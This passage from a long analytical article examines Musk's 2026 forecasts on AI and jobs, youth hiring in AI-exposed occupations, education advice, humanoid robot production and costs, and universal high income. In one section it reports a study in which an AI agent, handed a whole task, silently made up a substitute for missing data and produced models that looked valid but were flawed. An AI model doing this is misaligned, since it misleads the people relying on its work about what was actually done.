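A transition makes the two claims consistent, but the White House claim would then be true only temporarily. If Musk's dates are right, someone who started work at 22 in 2026 would be between 31 and 42 when work became optional. "Jobs have always changed" would therefore apply only to the first part of that person's career.

The transition would also have to be slow enough for people to move into other work. If people work for about 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of them retire each year, so an occupation that stopped hiring could shrink by half in 20 years without laying anyone off. If AI can do the work within five years, employers who want to replace people that quickly will have to lay them off. Human computers had about two decades to adjust, but a change "like lightning" would give workers much less time. A 50-year-old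 bookkeeper can't easily become an electrician, especially if a robot may be able to do that job before she has finished paying for the training.

IBTimes UK contrasts Musk's prediction with research by the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for work, which suggests that AI will transform most of the jobs it affects rather than eliminate them. The research covers generative AI, which produces text and images, so it is more relevant to the next few years than to a world with superintelligence.

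### US unemployment in 2026

At the White House, Musk cited Trump as saying that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong. The claim about unemployment was correct. The latest rate available that day was 4.1%, for August. *The Employment Situation* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives 4.2% for September and 4.1% for October, and puts the rate between 4.1 and 4.3% in every month since March. The rate fell to 4.0% in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects the Bureau's figures.

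| Month | Unemployment rate | Share of people aged 16 and over who were working or looking for work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.5% | 62.5% |
| March 2026 | 4.3% | 61.9% |
| August 2026 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| September 2026 | 4.2% | 61.8% |
| October 2026 | 4.1% | 61.9% |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 61.8% |

Rummell reported in *Delayed jobs report hits mark, but unemployment ticks up* that unemployment rose from 4.1% in June 2025 to 4.6% in November, though the Bureau has since revised the November figure to 4.5%. By August 2026 the rate was back to its June 2025 level. It was still higher than the 3.4% of early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but that was the lowest rate in more than 50 years.

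The second part of the claim, about strong demand, is much weaker. Only people who are looking for work count as unemployed, and the last column of the table shows that fewer people were working or looking. The share of people with a job fell from about 59.7% in November 2025 to 59.1% in August 2026, and recovered only to 59.3% by November. So unemployment fell over the year even though a smaller share of people had work. Retirements and the new population estimates that the Bureau introduces every January may explain some of the decline.

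Job growth was also slow, averaging 48,000 a month in the year before October, in a country with more than 160 million workers. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that an average of 47,000 new jobs a month over the latest three months was probably enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was close to zero. When few new workers arrive, unemployment can stay low without much job growth, so low unemployment in 2026 is a weaker sign of demand for workers than it would have been a few years earlier.

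Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A single month like this is weak evidence, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000. The Bureau also revises its figures a lot. Its estimate for September went from 29,000 new jobs to 60,000 and then to 3,000.

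None of this looks like mass replacement by AI. Professional and business services gained 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, even though the sector includes many lawyers, accountants and consultants whose work AI can partly do. But a large change for a small group can be hard to see in national totals.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of such a change comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford researchers used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Jobs in which AI could do many of the tasks are called AI-exposed.

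Across all ages, they found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed groups now had 89 and the others had 110, so the exposed groups had 19% fewer than if they had kept pace. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

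Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, both in exposed jobs and elsewhere. This pattern is what one would expect if firms wanted fewer people but preferred to wait for them to leave. Nearly the opposite happened to the telephone operators, where the women already in the job suffered most.

Young people have partly made up for this by taking other work, as young women did when AT&T automated its exchanges. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40, so the other jobs have not fully replaced the missing ones.

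Two further results suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on its chatbot Claude to separate jobs where people mostly hand tasks to the chatbot from jobs where they mostly work on tasks with it. Young people's employment fell in the first kind of job but showed no such pattern in the second. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in jobs with more of the second kind of use.

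Young people also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, the kind of material AI models are trained on, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. A new lawyer may know contract law mostly from books, while an older colleague also knows which clients will panic at the last minute. If firms stop training juniors now, they could run short of experienced staff in 20 years.

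Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. Their paper *Generative AI*, published in October 2026 by the Banque de France, the country's central bank, reports that hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

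Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in November, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must have caused that part of the decline. AI could still have made the decline somewhat worse in exposed jobs, but the study found no broad evidence of a substantial effect.

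### Other reasons for weak youth hiring

When firms hire less for any reason, young people suffer most, because they are the ones who need to be hired. CBS News, in *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, pointed to high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hire less. Adopting AI sounds better to investors than falling sales, and DG Trésor warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons.

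A general slowdown can't by itself explain why jobs exposed to AI did worse than others, but several specific explanations might. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested them by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Without adjustment, young people's employment grew by about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed.

- **Interest rates.** These rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation reacts to them left the gap at 18 points. The jobs that react most, such as construction, are often ones AI can't do.
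- **Technology firms.** They hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and a tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive for them. The gap hardly changed without computer occupations, and was only slightly smaller without technology firms.
- **Remote work.** The gap fell to about 15 points after adjusting for it.
- **Education.** The gap fell to about 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers with a degree.

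Remote work deserves more attention than that modest reduction suggests. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports researchers' argument that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. This is plausible because beginners learn a lot from sitting next to experienced colleagues. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI.

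The two explanations are hard to separate because AI can often do the same jobs that people can do entirely on a laptop. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this connection for France, where it reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Bank tellers and receptionists help separate the two explanations because their jobs are exposed to AI but hard to do from home. Young people also lost ground in such jobs in the Stanford data, so remote work is probably not the whole explanation.

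Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. That would reduce hiring in jobs that require a degree, many of which are exposed to AI. But AI is especially good at what people learn in formal education, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

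Some of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones in the first months of the pandemic, up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss returned them to their relative position of 2018 and 2019 by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain them.

The main reason to doubt the headline figure is that it may not apply to the whole country. ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical American firms and have more workers in exposed jobs. A national Census Bureau survey found a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The payroll data showed a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. The researchers' summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement,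 but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably caused some of it, given how long the decline has continued and how it follows the way people use AI, but 19% is probably too high an estimate of AI's effect on young Americans in exposed jobs.

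## Musk's advice to young people to study widely

A few days before the White House lunch, Musk recommended "as broad-based education as possible", including the arts, the sciences and engineering. In the same interview, he forecast a billion humanoid robots within ten years.

The interviewer worked for China Media Group, the state-owned company that runs the television network CCTV. CCTV published excerpts first, and 第一财经's *马斯克谈AI时代核心竞争力* (2026) carried the education advice at 9:37 a.m. on 23 September. The full interview followed on 25 September according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Money Might 'Not Even Matter'* (2026), or on 26 September according to Fore. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Tells Young People to Study Broadly* (2026) reports that the interview was recorded at Tesla's engineering headquarters in California, and that Musk meant the advice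 for people in general, although it has circulated as advice for Generation Z.

Hilotin seems to place the advice in a conversation with Peter Diamandis earlier in 2026. This is probably a mix-up, because his summary follows the Chinese interview very closely. Musk had given similar advice in late 2025, when he told Nikhil Kamath that anyone who went to college should learn as much as possible across a wide range of subjects.

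Musk said in the Chinese interview that robots will do what people ask, so people have to know what to ask for and "be able to formulate the question". He thinks wide general knowledge helps with this, and he compared it to prompt engineering, which means wording requests to an AI model to get better results.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave a good example of this in his newsletter in March 2025. His team needed artwork for an online course, and he would have asked an image generator for nice pictures of robots. A colleague knew enough art history to ask for a particular style and palette, and got much better pictures. But Ng told the story to persuade people to learn to code, because someone who knows the language of software can also tell a computer more exactly what they want. The same reasoning can also support studying one subject deeply.

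### Whether asking well will remain a skill

The way people worded their prompts used to make a large difference. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) compared people using an older and a newer version of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. The newer version gave better results, but only about half of the improvement appeared when the researchers ran prompts written for the older version on it. The rest came from people rewriting their prompts to suit the newer version.

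Newer language models seem to need less help of this kind. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested several well-known prompting techniques on 195 programming tasks. Adding two worked examples to the request raised the number of tasks solved by about 10% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 3% for the later GPT-4o. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step made it slightly worse. Showing it examples of wrong reasoning alongside right ones still helped by about 9%. A newer model in Alibaba's Qwen family also benefited more from examples than its predecessor had. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these results are a rough guide at best to the models of late 2026.

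*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) speculates that prompt engineering may shrink to "writing clear instructions", though its experiments covered only maths word problems. That would still leave something to learn, because many people can't write clear instructions.

Practice with AI may also help. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 4 points after adjusting for the task, the country and other differences. But these users may have differed from newer ones to begin with, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. The study also relied on Claude's own ratings of which conversations succeeded.

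SaaStr's *5 Key Takeaways from Anthropic's Latest Economic Index* goes further and calls prompting skill a "huge competitive advantage", citing a correlation of more than 0.92 between the sophistication of prompts and that of answers. The correlation is mainly evidence that Claude answers people at the level they write at, and a sophisticated answer can still be wrong.

Somebody has to notice when AI is wrong, and that takes knowledge of the subject. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals had the same AI agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions warned that the data didn't record who had left. If someone handed the agent the whole task, it made up a substitute for that missing record, using the same data it then used for its predictions.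 That is like assuming that people who send few emails are about to quit, then reporting that the number of emails predicts quitting with 90% accuracy. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw.

People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Those who knew data science more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's assumptions. Participants who trusted the agent felt more confident, but their work was no better. Twenty people are too few to prove much, and Ma and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for larger studies. Still, the study counts somewhat against Musk's advice to study widely, because the knowledge that seemed to help was in one technical field, data science.

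Companies can share some of that expertise. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff run A/B tests, in which a company shows groups of customers different versions of something and compares the results. An expert writes a procedure once, and anyone can then have an agent carry it out. Expert judgement spreads more slowly than procedures. A company might therefore need fewer experts but find it very hard to manage with none.

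People may also struggle to earn money from broad knowledge, because AI models have so much of it. For example, someone who has never heard of Art Deco can ask a chatbot for ten poster styles and pick one.

Musk's own forecasts make this problem worse. 凤凰网's *马斯克谈AI时代核心竞争力* (2026) reports the education advice alongside his earlier prediction that AI will do all digital work by the end of 2027. He also expects AI to become a "Stockfish-level" programmer as early as 2027, meaning it would beat human programmers as reliably as the chess program Stockfish beats grandmasters. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person and a computer together could play better chess than a computer alone. Now a grandmaster who overrules Stockfish's move usually chooses a worse one. If the same happens in other work, people will still have to tell AI what they want, but their expertise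 will no longer improve how AI does the work. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2030, well after Musk expects AI to be doing all digital work.

### Whether a broad education pays

The unemployment rate for recent graduates in the United States rose from 3.6% in 2019 to 5.7% in June 2026, when the rate for all workers was 4.1%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

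The bank also breaks the rate down by subject. In 2023, unemployment among recent graduates was 6.1% in computer science and 7.5% in computer engineering, but 3.2% in philosophy. However, about two in five philosophy graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree, compared with about one in six computer science graduates. Unemployment was 9.4% in anthropology and 7.8% in physics, which Musk studied. Some of the lowest rates were in subjects that prepare people for one particular job, such as nursing (1.4%) and civil engineering (1.0%).

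These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, and they are a poor test of Musk's advice because they record what people specialised in, not how widely they studied. A philosophy student who never took a science course, for example, had a narrower education than Musk recommends.

Studies of general and vocational schooling address the question more directly. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) used surveys from 11 countries in the 1990s. People with vocational training were more likely to have a job when young, but that advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship systems, such as Germany. One explanation is that specific skills go out of date, while general skills help people learn new work.

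But Hanushek and colleagues mostly compared older and younger people at one point in time, and the older ones may have differed in other ways. *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education* (Silliman and Virtanen, 2022) separates cause from effect better, by comparing Finnish applicants who narrowly got into a vocational or a general school with those who narrowly missed. Admission to the vocational track raised incomes at least into people's mid-thirties, and it didn't make them more likely to end up in jobs at risk from automation. The result applies to teenagers near the admission borderline, so it isn't a reason for a student who is keen on mathematics to leave school and learn a trade.

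Deming and Noray (2020) found in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* that the extra pay American graduates get for studying computer science or engineering is highest at the start of their careers and falls by more than half in the first decade. The skills these jobs require change quickly, so what a graduate learned at university loses value. This supports learning how to learn, but the technical graduates still earned more during that decade.

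The evidence that a broad education raises wages is mixed. It makes changing jobs easier, but it would be worth much less, at least in wages, if AI could do the new job before the worker learned it.

### Other advice for students

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who studied English literature and creative writing, largely agrees with Musk. He thinks the important thing is "knowing the right questions to ask" and having a sense of what might happen if ideas from different disciplines were combined. He recommends degrees that combine many subjects and advises against "rote programming", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Clark says that knowing history and the stories people tell about the future has been very useful in his work on AI. His career is weak evidence for the value of a literature degree, however, because conferences seldom invite literature graduates with less successful careers.

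Ng gives nearly the opposite advice. He wrote that people would look back on telling students not to code as some of the worst career advice ever given. He thinks AI will lead more people to program, as each earlier step that made programming easier did. Job growth over the past decade supports his view, since American jobs in science, technology, engineering and maths grew by 26% between 2013 and 2023, while other jobs grew by 9%. But unlike earlier programming tools, the "Stockfish-level" AI Musk predicts would not need a programmer.

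Jensen Huang of Nvidia also favours technical depth, but outside software. Asked in July 2025 what he would study if he were a student again, he said he would probably choose the physical sciences. That choice makes sense given that he expects robots to be the next big industry and his company sells the chips that would run them.

Musk has sometimes sounded less enthusiastic about the arts. At a campaign event in Pennsylvania in October 2024, he said the country needed electricians, plumbers and carpenters more than additional political science graduates. That is consistent with his prediction to Joe Rogan that skilled trades would outlast desk jobs. It doesn't contradict his advice to study widely, since an electrician can do that too, but only the trade would provide an income. He is more dismissive of long professional training. MEXC quotes him as saying that going to medical school will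 make no sense "unless you're doing it for social reasons".

### What the education would be for

If work becomes optional and money may not matter, few people will need a degree to earn a living. Learning to direct robots makes the most sense during the transition, while people still run businesses. After that, a robot more intelligent than its owner could work out what the owner wants by asking a few questions, as a good architect does with a client who knows nothing about buildings.

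Musk partly accepts this. He told Kamath that his older sons expect AI to make their skills unnecessary but want to go to college anyway, and he thought being around people their own age was reason enough to go.

The better reasons to study widely don't depend on having a job. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would no longer have to struggle for a living, and would face the problem of how to live "wisely and agreeably and well". Education helps with that. Someone who has learned some music hears more in a concert, and someone who knows Roman history will have a better week in Rome.

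Studying widely also helps people judge what is worth wanting. Musk says robots will build a castle for anyone who asks, but people will still have to decide whether living in one would be better than living near friends. AI could advise them, and those with some knowledge of the world can better tell good advice from flattery. If people are still in charge by then, voters would need the same judgement to decide how to share what the machines make.

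These benefits don't depend on whether Musk's forecast comes true, but most students starting now will probably need a wage for at least part of their lives. It makes sense for them to learn one subject or trade well enough to earn money from it and catch an AI's mistakes, and to study widely around it. It would be unwise to borrow heavily for a degree in the belief that money will soon stop mattering, because they may still have to repay the loan in 2036.

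## Whether humanoid robots can do the work

Musk expects at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years, and his age of abundance requires them to do almost any physical job. In the autumn of 2026 Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week and had not yet delivered any to outside customers.

Humanoids can already walk, run and dance. To be useful at work, they also have to handle objects, cope with situations that nobody programmed them for, run for years without an engineer beside them, and cost less than employing a person. The hardest parts are building the hands and collecting the data to train the software that controls them.

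### Why hands and data are the hard parts

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its skin and can thread a needle or carry a suitcase. A robot maker has to get a similar range out of small motors and gears. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), an Optimus engineer said on Tesla's earnings call of 21 October 2026 that the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware and that its custom gears might not be reliable enough. Musk agreed, saying that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal as human skin does.

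A robot hand that grips something every five seconds for 150 hours a week closes more than five million times a year. Even if it failed only once in a million grips, it would need a repair about every nine weeks.

Robots have no source of training data comparable to the internet. Language models learned from trillions of words people had already written, but nobody has kept a similar record of how hard to squeeze an egg or how a nut feels when it starts to cross-thread. Videos show how people move their hands but not how hard they press. Tesla collects driving data from millions of customers' cars, but it has no such fleet of Optimus robots.

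Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that the robots first learn from data on human movements and then practise by trial and error, both in simulation and in the real world. If 20,000 robots each practised for 150 hours a week, they would gain about 156 million hours of experience a year, roughly as much as 75,000 full-time workers. Most of that practice would take place in Tesla's own buildings, so the robots may still struggle with unfamiliar tasks in people's homes.

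### Optimus by December 2026

Tesla builds Optimus in Fremont, California, where it used to make its Model S and Model X cars. It designed the line to produce a million robots a year and has installed most of the equipment. Musk said on the October call that reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, would take at least a year because parts of the design are still changing. He expects Tesla to solve the remaining problems with the AI, the mechanics and the robot's lifespan around the end of 2027, and to start delivering robots to other companies then.

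Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the slowest supplier limits how fast the whole line can run. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) also reports that Tesla disclosed no production, order or revenue figures for the robot, and that Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

The best production figures come from a September report by The Information, which Lambert (2026) summarises in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Tesla increased production from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and managers wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. At that rate, Tesla could fill the Academy in 10 to 20 weeks.

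Tesla uses most of these robots for testing, training and data collection. The ones that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. They are also not the version Tesla intends to sell, which has to meet stricter durability standards. So Tesla has shown that it can manufacture hundreds of humanoids, but it has not yet shown that they are worth buying.

Musk kept to the same schedule at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), he expected "a very useful robot", built at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, and said Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. Tesla had not announced a price or opened orders. The forecast for homes looks especially optimistic. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that the first outside customers will use Optimus for dangerous, repetitive or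 round-the-clock industrial work, and that homes will come later, as production grows. Falls are also a greater risk in homes, because a family with a toddler can't easily fence off the robot as a factory can.

In October Musk also promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. In mid-November he again said it would come within two months. There is reason to reserve judgment until it appears, because Tesla employees remotely controlled some of Optimus's actions at a company event in October 2024. Musk himself argues that many humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that would fail in the real world.

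At the start of December, Tesla took part in a live demonstration of "Groktimus", an AI that plays computer games. It combines Tesla's vision technology with xAI's Grok models, and the companies presented it as a step towards general control of Optimus. 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, notes that foreign media called for verification of the technology. Even if it works as shown, playing computer games doesn't test the durability of the robot's fingers.

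### What other robots have shown

Musk says nobody is close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's robot company Boston Dynamics are at least as far along.

One of the best public results comes from Google DeepMind, which released a model in November 2026 that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements (Parada 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and place them in containers in the order the line needed them. They succeeded 96% of the time, with a second model keeping track of the overall job.

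This is real factory work, so it is better evidence than a dance. But 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not say how many attempts the robots made, how long each took or how fast the line ran. If a robot picked a bracket every 30 seconds, a 4% failure rate would mean about five mistakes an hour, each of which somebody would have to deal with.

Failures matter even more in long jobs. Suppose cleaning a kitchen takes 50 steps. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time would finish without a mistake on only 13% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it would do so on 95% of attempts. Real results could be better, because a robot that notices its mistakes can try again, though some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

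Reliability is improving fast. DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks and compared it with an earlier one. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three of the results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

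A robot that sweeps up successfully 52% of the time is not yet much use as a cleaner. But its success rate rose from 0% in one step, so it could become reliable within a few more.

General-purpose AI models may also be good at controlling robots. The Chinese brokerage CSC Financial thinks that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 show potential for this, and gives it as the main reason OpenAI reorganised its robotics team. A broker's opinion is weak evidence, but if CSC is right, advances in the main AI models could carry over to robots.

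Chinese companies ship the most humanoid robots and sell them at the lowest prices. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, more than 5,000 of them by AgiBot and more than 4,000 by Unitree. Unitree launched its G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. The basic versions of both came without working fingers. A walking robot can already be cheap, but these prices are little guide to the cost of one that can do a warehouse job.

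### How long a billion robots would take

If Optimus or a rival becomes good enough to do the work, manufacturers will still have to build a billion robots. How long that takes depends almost entirely on how long production keeps doubling. Tesla is preparing a second production line in Texas, where it eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year.

| Production | When the total reaches a billion |
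|---|---|
| 20,000 a week, the full rate at Fremont | After about 960 years |
| 11 million a year, the full rate at Fremont and in Texas | After about 91 years |
| 1 million in 2028, doubling every two years | 2045 |
| 1 million in 2028, doubling every year | 2037 |

If a million robots were built in 2028 and production doubled every year, there would be about 511 million by the end of 2036, half of what Musk predicts. There would be more than 16 billion by the end of 2041, when he expects 10 billion, so his figures roughly fit the yearly doubling he assumes.

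Even a starting point of a million humanoids in 2028 is ambitious, because output would have to double more than six times in three years from 13,000 in 2025. Other companies will build robots too, and if the whole industry made 10 million in 2028 and doubled its output every year, the total would reach a billion in 2034. But making 10 million in 2028 would require about 770 times the 2025 output.

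Robot production would have to double nine times between 2028 and 2037, or about once a year, and few complicated products have grown that fast for long. Ford took 14 years to go from about 11,000 Model T cars a year to about 2 million, doubling every 22 months. Tesla's car deliveries doubled about every 19 months between 2013 and 2023, then fell. American factories doubled their output of military aircraft about every year during the Second World War, from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, but that required a war economy and lasted four years.

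The most encouraging precedent is the iPhone. Apple sold its billionth in 2016, nine years after the first. But a phone weighs less than 200 grams and has almost no moving parts, and the electronics industry already made most of what Apple needed.

Robot makers can't yet get enough gears to build humanoids by the million. Many robot joints use a harmonic reducer, a compact gear set that turns the fast, weak spin of a small motor into slow, strong movement. A million Optimus robots would need about 14 million reducers, around six times what the world now makes in a year, according to 肖 (2026), in *马斯克重磅表态：特斯拉80%收入将来自机器人*. Current world output would be enough for fewer than 170,000 robots a year. In the yearly-doubling example, manufacturers would build 512 million robots in 2037 and need about 3,000 times as many reducers as the world makes today. Tesla is developing its own gear-making method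 and production machines, which could help a lot, but it hasn't yet shown that they work at scale.

Magnets are a bigger obstacle to building a billion humanoid robots than the total amount of raw material. At 60 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 60 million tonnes, less than the vehicles made worldwide in a year. But each robot may need about 3 kilograms of strong rare-earth magnets for its motors. A billion would then need 3 million tonnes, or around 12 years of world production at the mid-2020s rate. China makes most of these magnets, and its export controls delayed Optimus in 2025.

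Electricity would also be a large but manageable problem. Tesla said in 2022 that its prototype used about 500 watts when walking briskly. A billion robots using that much around the clock would consume about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, which is roughly as much as the United States generates and a seventh of the world's generation. The factories and data centres supporting them would use additional electricity.

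Musk's answer to all of this is that robots will build the robots. At the December meeting he predicted a "robot explosion", according to 中财网's *马斯克股东会上：Optimus或贡献特斯拉80%收入* (2026). A rough calculation makes this more plausible than it sounds. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and all of that ultimately pays for human work at $30 an hour, in mines and workshops as well as on the assembly line. Making the robot then takes 1,000 hours of work, which another robot working 150 hours a week at a human pace could do in about seven weeks. If building the extra factories and machines took another 3,000 hours per robot, the number of robots could still double in about six months.

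So a shortage of labour wouldn't prevent yearly doubling if robots could do every job involved. Delays that extra workers can't remove, such as the years it takes to get a permit for a mine, might still prevent it. As of December 2026, robots can do very few of these jobs. Until they can do most of them, earlier products are the better guide, and they suggest a billion robots in the 2040s rather than by 2036. Superintelligence could bring that date forward by designing better hands and factories, but the date would then depend mainly on when superintelligence arrives.

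### What an hour of robot work would cost

A robot's hourly cost is its price spread over its working life, plus upkeep, electricity and the pay of anyone who supervises it. If it works at half a person's speed, each task costs twice as much as it would at the person's speed.

Tesla hasn't set a price for Optimus, but ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reports that the robot's manufacturing cost is approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. The Cybercab sells from $29,990, so $30,000 is a reasonable guess for Optimus. The other inputs below are assumptions, including an electricity price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

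| | Durable robot | Early factory robot | Robot that wears out in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | 5 years | 2 years | 1 month |
| Upkeep per year | $3,000 | $6,000 | None |
| Hours worked per week | 150 | 80 | 150 |
| Supervision | None | One technician at $30 an hour for ten robots | None |
| Speed compared with a person | Same | Half | Same |
| Cost of one human hour of work | $1.23 | $16 | $46 |

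The last column reflects a problem Musk raised on the October call, when he said Tesla had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month of use. US workers who move goods by hand earned about $18 an hour in 2024, before benefits. The durable robot would cost less than a tenth of that per hour, the early factory robot slightly less than the worker, and the robot that lasts a month more than twice as much as the worker.

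Supervision could easily cancel the early robot's advantage. If the technician could supervise only two robots instead of ten, the cost would rise from $16 to about $40, so 96% reliability may not be enough to replace a worker even when the robot itself is cheap. Employers would probably start with dangerous work or work that is hard to staff at night, where they already pay people more.

Humanoids also have to compete with specialised machines. Factories worldwide had more than 4.6 million industrial robots in 2024, mostly arms bolted to the floor, and a dishwasher will probably always wash dishes better than a humanoid. If specialised machines do much of the work, Musk's predicted abundance could require fewer humanoids than he predicts.

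At $1.23 an hour, the durable robot would cost less than any legal full-time wage in the United States, but more than twice the minimum wage in Bangladesh's clothing factories, which is about 50 cents an hour. To match the Bangladeshi wage, a robot with the same life and upkeep rate would have to sell for about $11,000. Unitree already sells a humanoid for less, but it has no fingers, so it can't sew.

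## Whether a universal high income could be paid

Cheap robots would lower the cost of making goods, but people without wages would still need money to buy them. In posts on X in April and June 2026, Musk proposed that the US government send people that money. This could cause inflation, because sending everyone cash doesn't by itself increase the supply of goods. Musk answered in the April post that AI and robots would increase output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply", Fox Business reports. By June he expected output to grow so much faster than the money supply that it would cause deflation, a general fall in prices, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Despite his new trillionaire status*.

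### Musk's claim about inflation

Economists relate money to prices with the equation of exchange:

MV = PY

- **M** is the money supply, meaning all the money that people and businesses hold.
- **V** is velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for something newly produced.
- **P** is the average level of prices.
- **Y** is real output, the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year.

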